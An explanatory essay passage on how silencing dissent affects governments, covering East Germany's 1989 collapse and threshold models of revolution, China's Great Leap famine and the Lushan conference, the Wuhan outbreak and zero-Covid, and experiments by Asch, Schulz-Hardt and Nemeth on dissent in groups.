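East Germans could complain legally by sending an *Eingabe*, or petition, to any office from the local housing department up to Honecker, and a 1975 law gave officials four weeks to reply. Historians estimate that people sent between half a million and a million a year, or one for every 16 to 33 residents. Housing was the most common subject. Some people warned that unless they got help, they would apply to leave for the West or refuse to vote, much as the invented man in the Chinese county experiment hinted at group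 action.

East Germany had a great many recorded grievances despite almost no measured unrest. The petitions helped keep the streets quiet, partly because some people got a flat and partly because each family wrote privately and did not learn how many of its neighbours had done the same. The totals are hard to interpret, however, because people who write still expect that someone may help. The political scientist Martin Dimitrov argues from records in communist Bulgaria that a fall in complaints was the more worrying sign, because it meant people had given up on the government.

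### Ten people and one changed mind

Officials could know that people were unhappy and still have no idea what those people would do. Kuran (1989) explained why in *Sparks and prairie fires*, published that April, using the French, Russian and Iranian revolutions as examples. He argued that people misrepresent their political preferences in public (preference falsification) as long as the opposition looks weak, and that this makes the opposition look weaker than it is.

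Kuran's model compares what a person gains from each public position. Let S be the share of the population that he expects to oppose the government openly, and let x, between 0 and 1, be how strongly he prefers the opposition in private. F is the social reward for siding with the opposition and f the reward for siding with the government, and each grows with the number of people on that side. N is the satisfaction of being honest about one's views. He opposes the government openly when

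F(S) + N(x) > f(1 − S) + N(1 − x)

Someone who detests the government will do this when S is still small, while a mild critic will wait until S is much larger. A person's threshold is the value of S at which he switches. The formula leaves out the benefits of a new government because one person's choice hardly affects whether it comes. The American sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) had already used thresholds to model riots, in which the risk of arrest falls as the crowd grows.

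Suppose that two towns have ten residents each, and that each resident will join a protest once a certain number of others have joined.

| | Residents' thresholds | Number who protest |
|---|---|---|
| Town A | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1 |
| Town B | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 |

In Town A, the resident with a threshold of 0 goes out alone. Everyone else is waiting for at least two people, so nobody follows. In Town B, one resident has a threshold of 1, so he joins the first. The person with a threshold of 2 then joins them, and so on until all ten are in the street.

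Before the first person goes out, both towns are silent, so nobody could tell them apart by public behaviour alone. Even a perfect secret survey would find nearly the same average threshold in each, 4.6 in Town A and 4.5 in Town B. To predict the outcome, the police would have to know each resident's threshold, which the residents may not know themselves. Modern predictive surveillance faces the same problem.

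Arresting the first protester prevents a protest, but perhaps not for long. If the police in Town B jail the resident with a threshold of 0, the other nine stay at home, but the arrest doesn't change their thresholds. If the most timid of them, whose threshold is 9, then loses his job and stops caring what happens to him, his threshold falls to 0 and all nine come out.

Kuran measures this danger, or revolutionary potential, as the size of the shift that a revolution would bring minus the size of the shock needed to start it. If open support for the opposition would jump from zero to 80%, but only once people expected it to reach 50%, the revolutionary potential is 0.3. If support would jump to 100% once people expected 20%, the potential is 0.8. In both cases, open opposition is zero until the shock comes.

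Experts made this mistake about Iran. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah fled, the CIA judged the country to be an island of stability in a sea of turbulence. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who replaced him, privately doubted in the spring of 1978 that the revolution would succeed. In *Now out of Never* (1991), Kuran applied his theory to Eastern Europe and argued that people there had misled themselves as well as their rulers. When the Allensbach Institute, a West German pollster, asked East Germans in early 1990 whether they had expected the revolution, about three-quarters said it had completely surprised them. People usually exaggerate afterwards how much they foresaw, so this is fairly strong evidence that most East Germans had not expected it.

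### Thirteen Mondays in Leipzig

The marches grew out of weekly prayers for peace at St Nicholas Church. Churches were among the few places where critics, religious or not, could meet. The first two figures in the table come from *September 25, 1989* and *October 2, 1989*, both by the museum Runde Ecke Leipzig.

| Monday | Estimated turnout | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 25 September | 5,000 | The crowd surprised the police, who did not intervene |
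| 2 October | up to 20,000 | Police used shields, batons and dogs |
| 9 October | 70,000 | About 8,000 police and soldiers stood ready, then withdrew |
| 16 October | 120,000 | Honecker fell two days later |
| 23 October | 250,000–320,000 | Marchers also protested against Krenz |
| 6 November | over 300,000 | The Wall opened three days later |

Leipzig had about 500,000 residents, though some marchers came from elsewhere. Estimates of crowds this large are rough. German History in Documents and Images gives the lower figure for 23 October, and Lohmann puts the peak at 6 November.

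Safety in numbers explains part of the growth. If the police could arrest 500 people in an evening, a marcher's risk of arrest was 10% on 25 September and 0.7% on 9 October. But on 9 October many people feared that the police would shoot, as Chinese soldiers had done in Beijing that June, and a large crowd gives little protection against gunfire.

Susanne Lohmann, a political scientist, offers another explanation in *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* (1994), which covers 42 Monday demonstrations in five cycles between 1989 and 1991. In a simple threshold model, a big crowd makes it safer or more rewarding to act on an opinion that people already hold. In Lohmann's account, the crowd also changes their opinion. Each resident knows only a little about how bad the government is, from his own flat, factory or dealings with officials. When he sees thousands of others take a risk, he learns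 that their experience has been bad too.

People learn from a protest by comparing the turnout with what they expected. A crowd of 70,000 is very informative if everyone expected 20,000, while a crowd of 250,000 may be a disappointment if everyone expected 300,000. People also learn from who marches. Committed dissidents would march under almost any communist government, so seeing them reveals little about this one. Neighbours learn much more when ordinary, moderate people march. The marchers in Leipzig sent this signal peacefully. Bueno de Mesquita (2017) describes rebels who use violence to send a similar one, because people assume that a group could not carry out many attacks without local support.

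Lohmann's theory also explains why the demonstrations faded. Once everyone knew what the government was like, people had little more to learn from another march. A simpler explanation is that the marchers had got most of what they wanted. The turnout figures fit both explanations, and they don't measure people's beliefs or motives.

Survey evidence is also inconclusive. In late 1990, the sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp and two colleagues asked 1,300 Leipzig residents about the protests, and many said they had believed their participation would make a difference. Lohmann points out that the respondents already knew the protests had succeeded, and doubts that they would have given the same answers after a failure.

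She also shows that the same people can produce very different amounts of protest. In her example, ten people can overthrow a government if at least three of them revolt. Success is worth 1 to everyone, but each person who revolts loses a random amount between 0 and 1, which only he knows. He revolts if this loss is smaller than the chance that his participation will decide the outcome. People's expectations match what others do in three situations. In the first, nobody revolts and the government never falls. In the second, each person has a 3.6% chance of revolting, and the government falls about one time in 200. In the third, each has a 28% chance, and it falls more than half the time. The government's conduct and the people's grievances are identical in all three.

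### Outside causes and lasting dictatorships

Many historians would give more weight to events abroad. The Soviet Union used tanks to save the East German government in 1953, but under Mikhail Gorbachev it did not intervene. On the day the Wall opened, the Soviet Politburo did not discuss Germany, according to The New York Review of Books. Hungary opened its border with Austria, and tens of thousands of East Germans left that summer through Hungary, Poland and Czechoslovakia. The Albert Einstein Institution's *Nonviolent Struggle and the Revolution in East Germany* treats this flight and the demonstrations as the two key causes of the collapse. East Germany's economy was also in serious trouble.

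These causes are compatible with Kuran's theory. A ruler who has lost the backing of a foreign army is less able to punish people, so their thresholds fall. The theory also explains why the change was so sudden. But someone who knew in 1988 that Soviet troops would stay in their barracks might have predicted the collapse without any theory about thresholds. Chance also mattered, because on 9 October local commanders had no precise orders from Berlin and faced a much larger crowd than they had prepared for. If they had opened fire, the cascade might have ended that night.

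A more serious weakness is that nobody can observe thresholds, so one can explain any outcome afterward by assuming they were low enough for an uprising or too high for one. Kuran's prediction that revolutions will keep surprising people is testable in principle, but it doesn't help anyone tell which calm countries are likely to erupt.

Most calm countries stay calm for a long time. A forecaster who said every year from 1954 to 1989 that East Germany would have no mass protests would have been right 35 times out of 36. Kuran cites the economist Gordon Tullock, who observed that terribly inefficient governments, such as those of Albania and North Korea, tend to survive indefinitely while their elites stay united. Albania's government fell within three years, but North Korea's is still in power. Apolte (2010) argues in *Why is there no Revolution in North‐Korea?* that a shared interest in revolt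 does not lead to revolt, because each person would rather leave the danger to others. Research on France supports this, as the level of collective violence there between 1830 and 1960 was unrelated to hardship.

Slee (2012), in *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us*, describes a popular argument that states which depend on secrecy and preference falsification become vulnerable once social media makes information easy to share. China has had social media for well over a decade, and its censors' focus on posts about collective action may help explain why no such cascade has brought down its government.

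Low measured unrest is therefore decent evidence that next year will be quiet too, but poor evidence that people are content or that the government would survive a shock.

### Whether repression deters dissent

Comparative studies have reached different conclusions about whether punishing dissent now reduces it later. In a 2007 review, the American political scientist Christian Davenport noted findings that repression reduces dissent, increases it, does each at different times, or has no effect.

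Some of the disagreement comes from combining different kinds of repression. Christopher Sullivan (2016) used the archives of Guatemala's national police to separate action against secret organising from action against open protests and strikes. Dissent declined after the police broke up secret organising but escalated after they attacked open protests. This would help explain why Zersetzung worked for so long and why the beatings on 2 October did not keep people at home a week later.

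Karen Rasler (1996) found that repression during the Iranian revolution reduced protest at first but increased it over the following weeks. Mark Lichbach (1987) argued that governments provoke more dissent when they are inconsistent, punishing a protest one day and rewarding it the next. East Germany's leaders did something similar in October 1989, when they sent in the police, withdrew them and then removed Honecker as a concession. However, governments often become inconsistent as they lose control, so the inconsistency may be a symptom of weakness.

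Fear can also hide hostility for a long time. Arturas Rozenas and Yuri Zhukov (2019) compared Ukrainian communities that suffered more in the famine Stalin inflicted in the early 1930s with those that suffered less. The communities that suffered more behaved more loyally towards Moscow while it could credibly punish them again, and were more hostile to it whenever that threat faded. Someone who measured their loyalty only while they were afraid would have wrongly concluded that the terror had made them genuine supporters.

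Stasi surveillance continued to harm East Germans after their government collapsed. Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch (2021) compared neighbouring counties in different districts, where the Stasi had recruited informers at different rates. Decades after reunification, people in the counties with more informers trusted each other less, were less likely to vote and earned less.

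## Errors that went uncorrected: the Great Leap famine and the Wuhan outbreak

In East Germany, enforced silence eventually helped bring down the government that imposed it. When a government silences a critic who is right about a mistake, other people may suffer much sooner. In 1959 China's defence minister criticised a disastrous farm policy and lost his post, and in January 2020 police in Wuhan reprimanded a doctor who had warned colleagues about a new disease. The famine and the outbreak then got much worse, but both had other causes too, so the order of events alone doesn't show what effect the punishments had.

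### From false harvests to hunger

In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to outproduce Britain and reach communism before the Soviet Union, as the Association for Asian Studies' *China's Great Leap Forward* explains. Villagers farmed collectively and ate in communal kitchens. The government banned private stores of grain, so villagers had no reserves of their own if the collective's grain ran out.

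Local officials competed to announce record crops, which they called "satellites", and the party newspaper, *People's Daily*, celebrated them. *The Shadow Cost of State Violence* (He and Wu, 2025) cites estimates that reports overstated national grain output by 88% in 1958 and 59% in 1959. The state based its demands for grain on these reports. It took 40% more grain in 1959 than in 1957, although output had fallen by 13%.

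A hypothetical village shows how exaggerated harvest reports could cause a famine. It has 1,000 people and harvests 270 tonnes of grain. Each person needs at least 165 kg a year, the minimum official ration for a city adult who did little physical work. The table compares an honest report with one that overstates the harvest by 50%, under two possible grain levies.

| | Honest report | Report 50% too high |
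|---|---|---|
| Reported harvest | 270 tonnes | 405 tonnes |
| Levy of 30% of the reported harvest | 81 tonnes | 121.5 tonnes |
| Grain left per person | 189 kg | 148.5 kg |
| Levy of 80% of the reported surplus above 165 tonnes | 84 tonnes | 192 tonnes |
| Grain left per person | 186 kg | 78 kg |

With an honest report, the village can tolerate either levy. With the false one, the flat levy leaves it 10% short of the minimum it needs, and the levy on the surplus leaves it with less than half of that minimum. All of the nonexistent 135 tonnes count as surplus, so the state takes another 108 tonnes of real grain. The surplus levy is closer to what happened, because the central government told local officials to collect 80 to 90% of surplus grain.

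An official who had reported 405 tonnes could not easily explain why the grain was missing. Many officials accused farmers of hiding it. *Zhou Xun (ed), The Great Famine in China, 1958-1962* (Bernstein, 2013) reviews a collection of party documents that describe the searches. In Shizhu County in Sichuan, senior officials had junior ones beaten to make them find hidden grain, and the junior officials went home and tortured villagers. Across China, the state seized 39.7% of the crop in the 1959–60 season. It returned some to the countryside but kept 28% of the crop, a record.

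Estimates of excess deaths between 1959 and 1961 range from 16.5 million (Coale, 1981) through 30 million (Banister, 1987) to 45 million (Dikötter, 2010). Researchers have to infer these totals from incomplete records, later censuses, and assumptions about how many people would have died without the famine.

### The letter at Lushan

Mao knew a good deal about the damage before the famine was at its worst. Bernstein's earlier article, *Mao Zedong and the Famine of 1959–1960* (2006), describes how Mao strongly condemned officials in late 1958 for working peasants to exhaustion without enough food. Mao also recognised that officials did this partly because they feared being called "rightists", the label for people who doubted the party's policies.

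In July 1959 the party's leaders met at the mountain resort of Lushan. Li Rui, then one of Mao's secretaries, recalls in Time's *No Dissent* that he expected the meeting to moderate the Leap. During the meeting, defence minister Peng Dehuai set out the Leap's shortcomings in a private letter to Mao, who circulated it among the top leaders and treated it as an attack.

Mao (1959) replied on 23 July, in *Speech At The Lushan Conference*, with a serious argument for suppressing bad news. China had about 700,000 production brigades, the units that farmed together. If each made one mistake and the newspapers printed them all, he said, "people will have no heart for their work" and the state would collapse. Any large organisation makes more mistakes than a newspaper could usefully print, and reading about them constantly might well demoralise people. But Peng had written to Mao, the one man who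 could change the policy, not to a newspaper. In the same speech Mao urged his colleagues to listen to criticism, and said he had learned to listen for a week or two "and then counter-attack".

Peng lost his posts, and Mao revived the Leap along with a new campaign against rightists. The party labelled 3.65 million officials rightists in 1959–60 and later admitted that 70% of these labels were wrong. One commune secretary in Shizhu announced that any official who did not take part in beatings was a rightist. The campaign made moderation dangerous just before the autumn grain collection.

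The campaign also stopped reports from below. Bernstein counts six cases in the documents in which local authorities intercepted letters to Mao or other senior leaders. In Guizhou, a county party secretary had the police withhold 100 letters. In one of them, a propaganda department official told Mao about false harvest figures and mass starvation. The authorities publicly humiliated the official and sent him to do hard labour. In 2014, J. Prefecture's propaganda department was still preventing complaints from reaching its superiors, though by much gentler means.

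In He and Wu's data, the average county's death rate was 18 per 1,000 in 1959, 28 in 1960 and 16 in 1961, compared with 10 to 13 in normal years. Assuming a normal rate of 11.5, about three-fifths of the excess mortality over the three years came in 1960, after Lushan. Mao expressed concern again that spring but did not press officials to stop the abuses. In October he received a report on Xinyang, a prefecture where hunger and violence had killed 1.05 million people, and he ordered investigations. In 1961 the government sent large amounts of grain to the countryside and began to import more grain than it exported.

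In a speech in January 1962, Liu Shaoqi, the party's second-ranking leader, acknowledged that quite a few things in Peng's letter were correct and said that writing it was not an offence. Schoenhals and Stone (1990), in *More Edited Records*, translate this passage, which Liu's official selected works leave out. Liu still called the struggle against Peng "entirely necessary", because Peng supposedly led a clique with foreign connections, but he said that other people who had made the same criticisms had a right to do so. Schoenhals and Stone find little support for the charges against Peng. Liu's distinction would not have helped critics in 1959, who had no way to know whether the party would judge them by the accuracy of their criticism or by their associations.

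### Fear, ambition and fixed quotas

The famine might have been nearly as bad without Lushan if its main cause was the way the state collected grain. Meng, Qian and Yared (2015) make the best case for this in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, using data from 19 provinces. They calculate that the countryside still had 2,329 calories per person per day after the state took its share of the 1959 harvest. People needed about 804 to stay alive and 1,871 for heavy work and healthy growth. There was enough food on average, so the deaths must have come from how it was distributed.

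They also found that more people died in the places that grew more grain per head, which was not true in normal years. They argue that this happened because the government fixed each region's quota in advance, using harvest figures that were often two or more years old, and took a larger share from productive regions. In their simplified example, two farming regions need 100 tons each.

| | Region A | Region B |
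|---|---|---|
| Normal harvest | 250 | 170 |
| Fixed quota | 106 | 29 |
| Left in a normal year | 144 | 141 |
| Harvest after a 20% fall | 200 | 136 |
| Left after a 20% fall | 94 | 107 |

After the bad harvest, the two regions together still have 201 tons, just enough for both, but the region with the better land goes hungry. Nobody in this example has lied or silenced anyone. Meng and colleagues estimate that rigid quotas explain 32–43% of the famine deaths. Measures of political zeal, such as the number of people purged in each province in 1957, explained very little of the difference between provinces.

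But the quotas were rigid partly because Beijing could not trust what local officials told it. Officials under-reported harvests to keep grain and over-reported them to win favour, and a fixed quota gave them less reason to do either. Meng and colleagues also think the state could have taken less grain in 1959, and fewer people could have died, if the leaders had believed Peng. He wrote in July and the state collected most of the grain in October and November, so there was time to change the quotas.

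*The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (Kung and Chen, 2011) compares provinces led by full members of the party's Central Committee with those led by alternate members, who ranked just below them. Alternates had more to gain from a promotion, since full membership brought much greater privileges and promotion beyond it was very hard to get. In provinces led by alternates, excess grain procurement was about 3% higher and the excess death rate about 1.11 per 1,000 higher. Political rank alone explained 16.83% of the excess death rate.

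These numbers are now hard to rely on. The American Political Science Review, which published them, warned in an *Expression of Concern* (2023) that possible errors in the models and indicators made the core findings unreliable, and that the original data were unavailable. Kung (2014), in *The Emperor Strikes Back*, had already retested the idea by comparing officials just above and just below the cut-off for full membership. The gap in grain procurement was three times as large among these officials as among all members. This comparison is better in principle because officials near the cut-off should be more alike, but the idea still needs to be confirmed with open data.

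He and Wu tested the effect of fear more directly. In 1957 Mao had invited criticism of the party and then punished nearly half a million people, including many who had responded. The study compared what happened during the Leap in 1,389 counties with different numbers of victims. Going from 55 victims to 226 raised by 11 percentage points the chance that the state left a county with less than 165 kg of grain per person, and raised the annual death rate from about 26 to 28 per 1,000. Counties with more victims were also somewhat more likely to announce record harvests in *People's Daily*, though that evidence is weaker.

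The result held in counties that changed their party secretary after the purge, and two earlier campaigns of repression, which had nothing to do with grain, showed no similar effect. Both findings count against the explanation that counties that punished many critics had more fanatical leaders. An increase of 2 deaths per 1,000 is small compared with the whole famine. But a comparison between counties can only detect the effect of officials in some counties being more frightened than those in others. It misses any effect of the fear that officials felt everywhere after Lushan, so it probably understates the harm done by silencing critics.

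### Would a free press have prevented it?

The Indian economist Amartya Sen argues in *Development as Freedom* (1999) that no famine has ever occurred in a functioning democracy. He thinks famines are fairly easy to prevent because they usually threaten only a small part of the population, and a government can give those people food or paid work. Rulers do not go hungry themselves, so they need a reason to act. Elections and opposition parties give them one, and a free press reports early where people are starving. He mainly compares China with India, which was also very poor but has had no famine on that scale since independence in 1947.

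Sen points out that Mao conceded part of this in 1962, when he told party officials that without democracy the leaders could not know what was happening below them. But Mao was talking about information, and did not intend to let voters remove him. Events at Lushan suggest that leaders' incentive to act matters at least as much. Mao had Peng's letter and knew about the deaths in 1958, and he could safely ignore both.

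Critics of Sen's claim cite several counter-examples. The political scientist Olivier Rubin (2009) examined Bihar in India in 1966–67, Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005, where people died of hunger under elected governments. Sen's defenders reply that these were much smaller disasters, or that relief stopped them from becoming famines. Sudan is a harder case for them because it had an elected government in 1988, when famine killed perhaps 250,000 people in the south. But the country was at war, and much of the south had been unable to vote in the 1986 election, so the government did not depend on the votes of the people who were starving. This is a fair defence, but if every democracy that has a famine is judged not to have been functioning, Sen's claim becomes true by definition.

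Democracy also does much less about hunger that never becomes news. Sen and the economist Jean Drèze estimated in 1989 that, because India's ordinary death rate was higher than China's, India had as many extra deaths every eight years as China had in its famine. And China has avoided another famine without elections. The state reduced its share of the grain from almost 30% in 1960 to about 10% by 1965. Sen's claim is best understood as one about speed, because an autocracy can correct a fatal mistake, but nobody can force it to do so before millions have died.

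### Wuhan, 30 December to 23 January

China built a national online system for reporting infectious diseases after the SARS epidemic of 2003, when officials hid cases. The system was meant to let hospitals alert Beijing without going through local governments. *The New York Times* reported in March 2020 that Wuhan's officials had told hospitals to clear cases with them before reporting them.

| Date | Event |
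|---|---|
| 30 December 2019 | Wuhan's health commission warns hospitals internally about an unexplained pneumonia. Li Wenliang, an eye doctor, tells former classmates in a private chat group about seven cases of "SARS" |
| 31 December | The commission announces 27 cases and reports no clear evidence that people are infecting each other |
| 1 January 2020 | The city closes the market linked to many of the cases. Police announce that they have dealt with eight people for spreading rumours |
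| 3 January | Police make Li sign a reprimand for false statements that "severely disturbed the social order" |
| 11 January | The city reports 41 cases, then no new ones for several days while the provincial legislature meets. A Shanghai laboratory publishes the virus's genome, and the authorities close it the next day |
| 14 January | The national health minister tells provincial officials in a closed meeting that this is the most severe challenge since SARS |
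| 18 January | A Wuhan neighbourhood holds a banquet for about 40,000 families |
| 20 January | Zhong Nanshan, a leading lung specialist, says on state television that people are infecting each other |
| 23 January | The government seals off Wuhan, a city of 11 million |

Li mistakenly called the disease SARS, when it was caused by a closely related virus, but his advice to be careful was right. On 28 January, an article on the Supreme People's Court's social media account said it might have been fortunate if the public had believed the "rumour" and started wearing masks. Li caught the virus at work, and his death on 7 February caused an outpouring of anger online. In March the National Supervisory Commission, China's top anti-corruption agency, found that the reprimand was improper and that the police had not followed the correct procedure. Wuhan's police withdrew the reprimand, apologised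 to Li's family and disciplined two officers.

The reprimand probably did more harm by discouraging other doctors from speaking than by suppressing Li's information, which the health commission already had. State television had broadcast the news about the eight rumour-spreaders nationwide. Ai Fen, the emergency doctor whose photograph of a laboratory report had reached Li, later said that her hospital had rebuked her harshly and told her not to discuss the disease. Hospital staff were the most likely to notice that patients were infecting nurses, which the public did not hear until 20 January.

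In Taiwan, a health official named Lo Yi-chun read a copy of Li's messages on an internet forum early on 31 December. The government began checking passengers on flights from Wuhan that day.

### What earlier action could have done

Shengjie Lai and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of non-pharmaceutical interventions to contain COVID-19 in China*, modelled the epidemic using location data from mobile phones. They estimated that mainland China had about 114,000 cases by the end of February 2020, and calculated how many it would have had if it had introduced the same measures sooner.

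| Measures introduced | Reduction in cases | Cases remaining |
|---|---|---|
| One week earlier | 66% | about 39,000 |
| Two weeks earlier | 86% | about 16,000 |
| Three weeks earlier | 95% | about 6,000 |

The effect is so large because infections were doubling roughly every five days, so each week of delay almost tripled the number of cases.

The police reprimanded Li 20 days before the lockdown, but the reprimand can't be blamed for 95% of the cases. That estimate assumes that the government could have imposed the whole package of travel bans, isolation and closures at the earlier date, and that people would have complied just as well. No government would have sealed off a city of 11 million on 3 January because of a few dozen cases. The one-week figure is a better guide, because officials knew enough to warn people by the time of the minister's closed meeting, nine days before the lockdown.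 A warning alone would have achieved less than a lockdown and might well not have prevented the pandemic, but it might have stopped the banquet and persuaded some of the five million people who left Wuhan before 23 January to stay at home.

Open societies also did badly, despite having much more notice. Britain went into lockdown on 23 March, two months after Wuhan, although its scientists and newspapers had been free to discuss the virus throughout. In November 2025, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry cited a modelling estimate that locking down one week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England in the first wave. Free speech lets people give warnings, but governments can still ignore them. The US Navy even removed Captain Brett Crozier from command after his letter asking for help with an outbreak on his ship reached the press.

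### Order as a success, and the end of zero-Covid

China's leaders presented the rest of 2020 as a victory for discipline, with good reason. Jiangmei Liu and colleagues (2021) compared death registrations for the first three months of 2020 with those of a year earlier and found that deaths rose by 56% in Wuhan but fell slightly in the rest of the country. By the end of the year, China had officially recorded fewer than 5,000 Covid deaths, while the United States had about 350,000. Even if the Chinese figure is much too low, the lockdowns clearly saved a great many lives.

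They depended on people obeying rules about movement, which is different from keeping quiet about the rules. Taiwan, with a free press and competitive elections, had seven Covid deaths in 2020, and New Zealand had 25. Being islands helped both, but they show that a country could control the virus without punishing people who talked about it.

By 2022 the more contagious Omicron variant had made "zero-Covid", the policy of eliminating every outbreak, far more expensive. When the head of the World Health Organization called the policy unsustainable that May, Chinese censors removed his remarks from social media. On 24 November a fire in a block of flats in Urumqi killed ten people. Many people believed that lockdown barriers had trapped residents or delayed fire engines, but officials denied this. Over the next few days, crowds protested in Shanghai, Beijing, Wuhan and other cities. Many protesters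 held up blank sheets of paper to represent what they could not say, and some in Shanghai called for Xi Jinping to step down.

The government dropped most of its restrictions on 7 December. The timing suggests that the protests brought this forward, but they were not the only cause. The government had already loosened some rules on 11 November, the virus was spreading despite the controls, and local governments were running out of money to test everyone. The police tracked down and detained some of the protesters.

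The zero-Covid policy ended in winter, when only about 40% of people over 80 had received a booster vaccine. An open debate in the spring might have produced a plan to vaccinate the old before then. Hong Xiao and colleagues (2023) estimated in *Excess All-Cause Mortality in China After Ending the Zero COVID Policy* that 1.87 million more people aged 30 and over died in the next two months than usual. They had to work from obituaries at three universities and internet searches for funeral services, so the true number could be from 0.7 to 4.4 million. The government reported about 60,000 Covid-related deaths in hospitals for the five weeks to 12 January and did not count people who died at home.

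## Experiments on dissent and group error

Psychologists can give many groups the same problem and vary whether anyone in the group disagrees. Nobody can rerun historical events under different conditions in this way, such as Peng Dehuai's removal from office in 1959 or the police reprimands of January 2020. The experiments are small and artificial, but they test claims about criticism that philosophers made long before.

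### Mill and Popper on criticism

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that silencing an opinion does harm whether the opinion is true, partly true or false. If it is true, people lose the chance to correct a mistake. People in every age have felt certain of things that later ages found absurd, so rulers may be wrong even when they feel certain that an opinion is false. More often, the accepted opinion and the dissenting one each contain part of the truth, so people need to hear both. Even a completely false opinion is useful, because people who never have to defend their beliefs forget the reasons for them and hold them as "dead dogma".

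Mill agreed that governments have to act on their best judgement even though they can be wrong. But he thought people have good reason to trust an opinion only if everyone has been free to attack it and nobody has refuted it. A government that bans such attacks therefore loses its good reason to trust its own judgement.

The Austrian-born philosopher Karl Popper made a similar argument about policy in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). Because reforms have unintended effects, Popper wanted governments to treat them as experiments and to prefer small ones, whose mistakes are easier to find and undo. A government can learn from such an experiment only if the people it hurts can say so. Popper thought that even a benevolent dictator would struggle to find out whether his measures worked, because people would be afraid to complain. A ruler who tries to rebuild a whole society has a worse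 problem, because he upsets so many people for so long that he has to ignore most complaints, including reasonable ones. The Great Leap Forward fits this description well.

These arguments rely on two assumptions, that people will speak up when they see a mistake and that others will think harder in response. Experiments can test both.

### The effect of one ally

*Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes an experiment in which a student sat in a room with six to eight others who were secretly working for Asch. Everyone had to say aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. In 12 of the 18 rounds, the others all gave the same wrong answer. Without group pressure, people make mistakes on this task less than 1% of the time. The 123 students Asch tested gave the majority's wrong answer 36.8% of the time, although about a quarter never did.

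Asch also varied the number of people who gave the wrong answer:

| People giving the wrong answer | Student's error rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6% |
| 2 | 13.6% |
| 3 | 31.8% |
| 4 | 35.1% |
| 15 | 31.2% |

Adding more than three opponents made little difference, but students made only a quarter as many errors when one other person gave the right answers. Their error rate also fell, to 9%, when the other dissenter chose a line that was further off than the majority's.

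In another version, the ally joined the majority after six rounds, and the student's errors rose to about the level of students who had never had an ally. They rose less if the ally left for an appointment with the dean. This result may not apply to politics, which is very different from judging lines, but if it does, a government gains more by making a critic recant in public than by removing him.

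Asch's students risked only embarrassment by disagreeing, while East Germans could lose their careers. Some students also decided that the majority must be right, so not all of them were hiding what they thought. *Manufacturing Pessimism* argues that people usually describe the experiments too gloomily, since most answers in the critical rounds were independent.

A recent Swiss study found the same effect seen in American students in the 1950s. In *The power of social influence*, Franzen and Mader (2023) repeated the experiment with 210 people at the University of Bern and found an error rate of 33%. Paying people for correct answers reduced it to 25%. They also asked political questions, such as whether trade unions should have more power, and found a conformity rate of 38%.

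Following other people can be reasonable for each person and still mislead the group. In an example from Zollman's *Beliefs and Social Networks* (2025), people privately draw three marbles each from a bag, then announce in turn whether they think it holds more red or more blue. Suppose the first person says red and the second draws two blues and a red. The first person must have drawn at least two reds, so the second has good reason to say red too. The third person hears "red" twice but has learned little more than what one person drew. A long line of sensible people can all announce the wrong colour, even if their draws together pointed to the right one. In laboratory versions, someone who ignores the others and answers from his own draw can help everyone after him.

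### Facts that no one person has

The facts that would reveal a bad policy are often known to different people. One official might know the size of the harvest, another the grain levy, and a villager who is hungry. Psychologists study this problem with "hidden profile" tasks, in which a group can find the best option only by combining what its members know.

In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006), Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues asked 135 groups of three students to choose an airline pilot from four candidates. Candidate C was clearly the best, but did not appear so from the information any one member had.

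| Candidate | What each member read | What the three knew together |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and D (each) | 4 good points, 2 bad | 4 good points, 6 bad |
| C | 3 good points, 3 bad | 7 good points, 3 bad |

All three members of a group read the same good points about candidates A, B and D, but each read different bad points. A therefore looked fine to everyone until they shared what they had read. The students first chose a candidate alone, and the researchers used these choices to form groups whose members agreed or disagreed. In a comparison condition, every member had all the information.

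| Group | Chose C |
|---|---|
| All members first favoured the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Members disagreed, but nobody favoured C | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Members disagreed, and one favoured C | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| Every member had all the information | 19 of 19 (100%) |

A dissenter who was right helped most, but groups also did better when their members disagreed, even if all of them were wrong. This supports Mill's claim that mistaken opinions are useful. Disagreement made groups talk for longer (26 minutes on average instead of 15) and mention more of the facts (71% instead of 54%). While arguing about A, B and D, they also talked more about C, the correct choice. One group whose members agreed from the start exchanged no facts before deciding.

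The benefit of mistaken dissent is less certain than it may look in the table, because the difference between 7% and 26% only just meets the usual standard of statistical significance. Almost three-quarters of the groups with mistaken dissent still chose the wrong pilot. Few students favoured C at first, so the researchers could not assign C's supporters entirely at random, and these supporters may have been unusually good judges.

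In an earlier experiment, the American psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus (1985) found no benefit from disagreement. Groups designed to disagree chose the best option 12% of the time, compared with 24% of groups designed to agree. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues point out that at most 15 of the 57 groups had the intended pattern of opinions, so it was a weak test.

### Sincere critics and devil's advocates

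An organisation whose members all agree could appoint someone to disagree. The Catholic Church did so from 1587, when it gave a "devil's advocate" the job of arguing against each proposed saint. Mill approved of the practice and recommended inventing the best opposing arguments when nobody made them. But he also thought people should hear arguments from those who really believe them.

The American psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested whether it matters if dissenters believe what they argue. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which groups of four decided how much compensation an injured person should get. Participants sat behind partitions and communicated by computer, which let the researchers write every message they received. Everyone favoured a low payment. Some participants then read arguments for a high payment from someone who seemed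 to believe them, while others read the same arguments from someone the experimenter had asked to play devil's advocate.

Participants who faced the apparently sincere critic considered both sides of the case. Those who faced the devil's advocate thought of more arguments for their own position, and the exercise seems to have reassured them that they had been right.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared sincere dissent with three kinds of devil's advocate in discussions of a management problem. Participants knew that one advocate privately agreed with the arguments and that another disagreed, but did not know what the third thought. Sincere dissent led people to propose more and better solutions than any of the three. This was true even for the advocate who agreed with the arguments, who differed from the sincere dissenter only in that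 the experimenter had asked her to argue.

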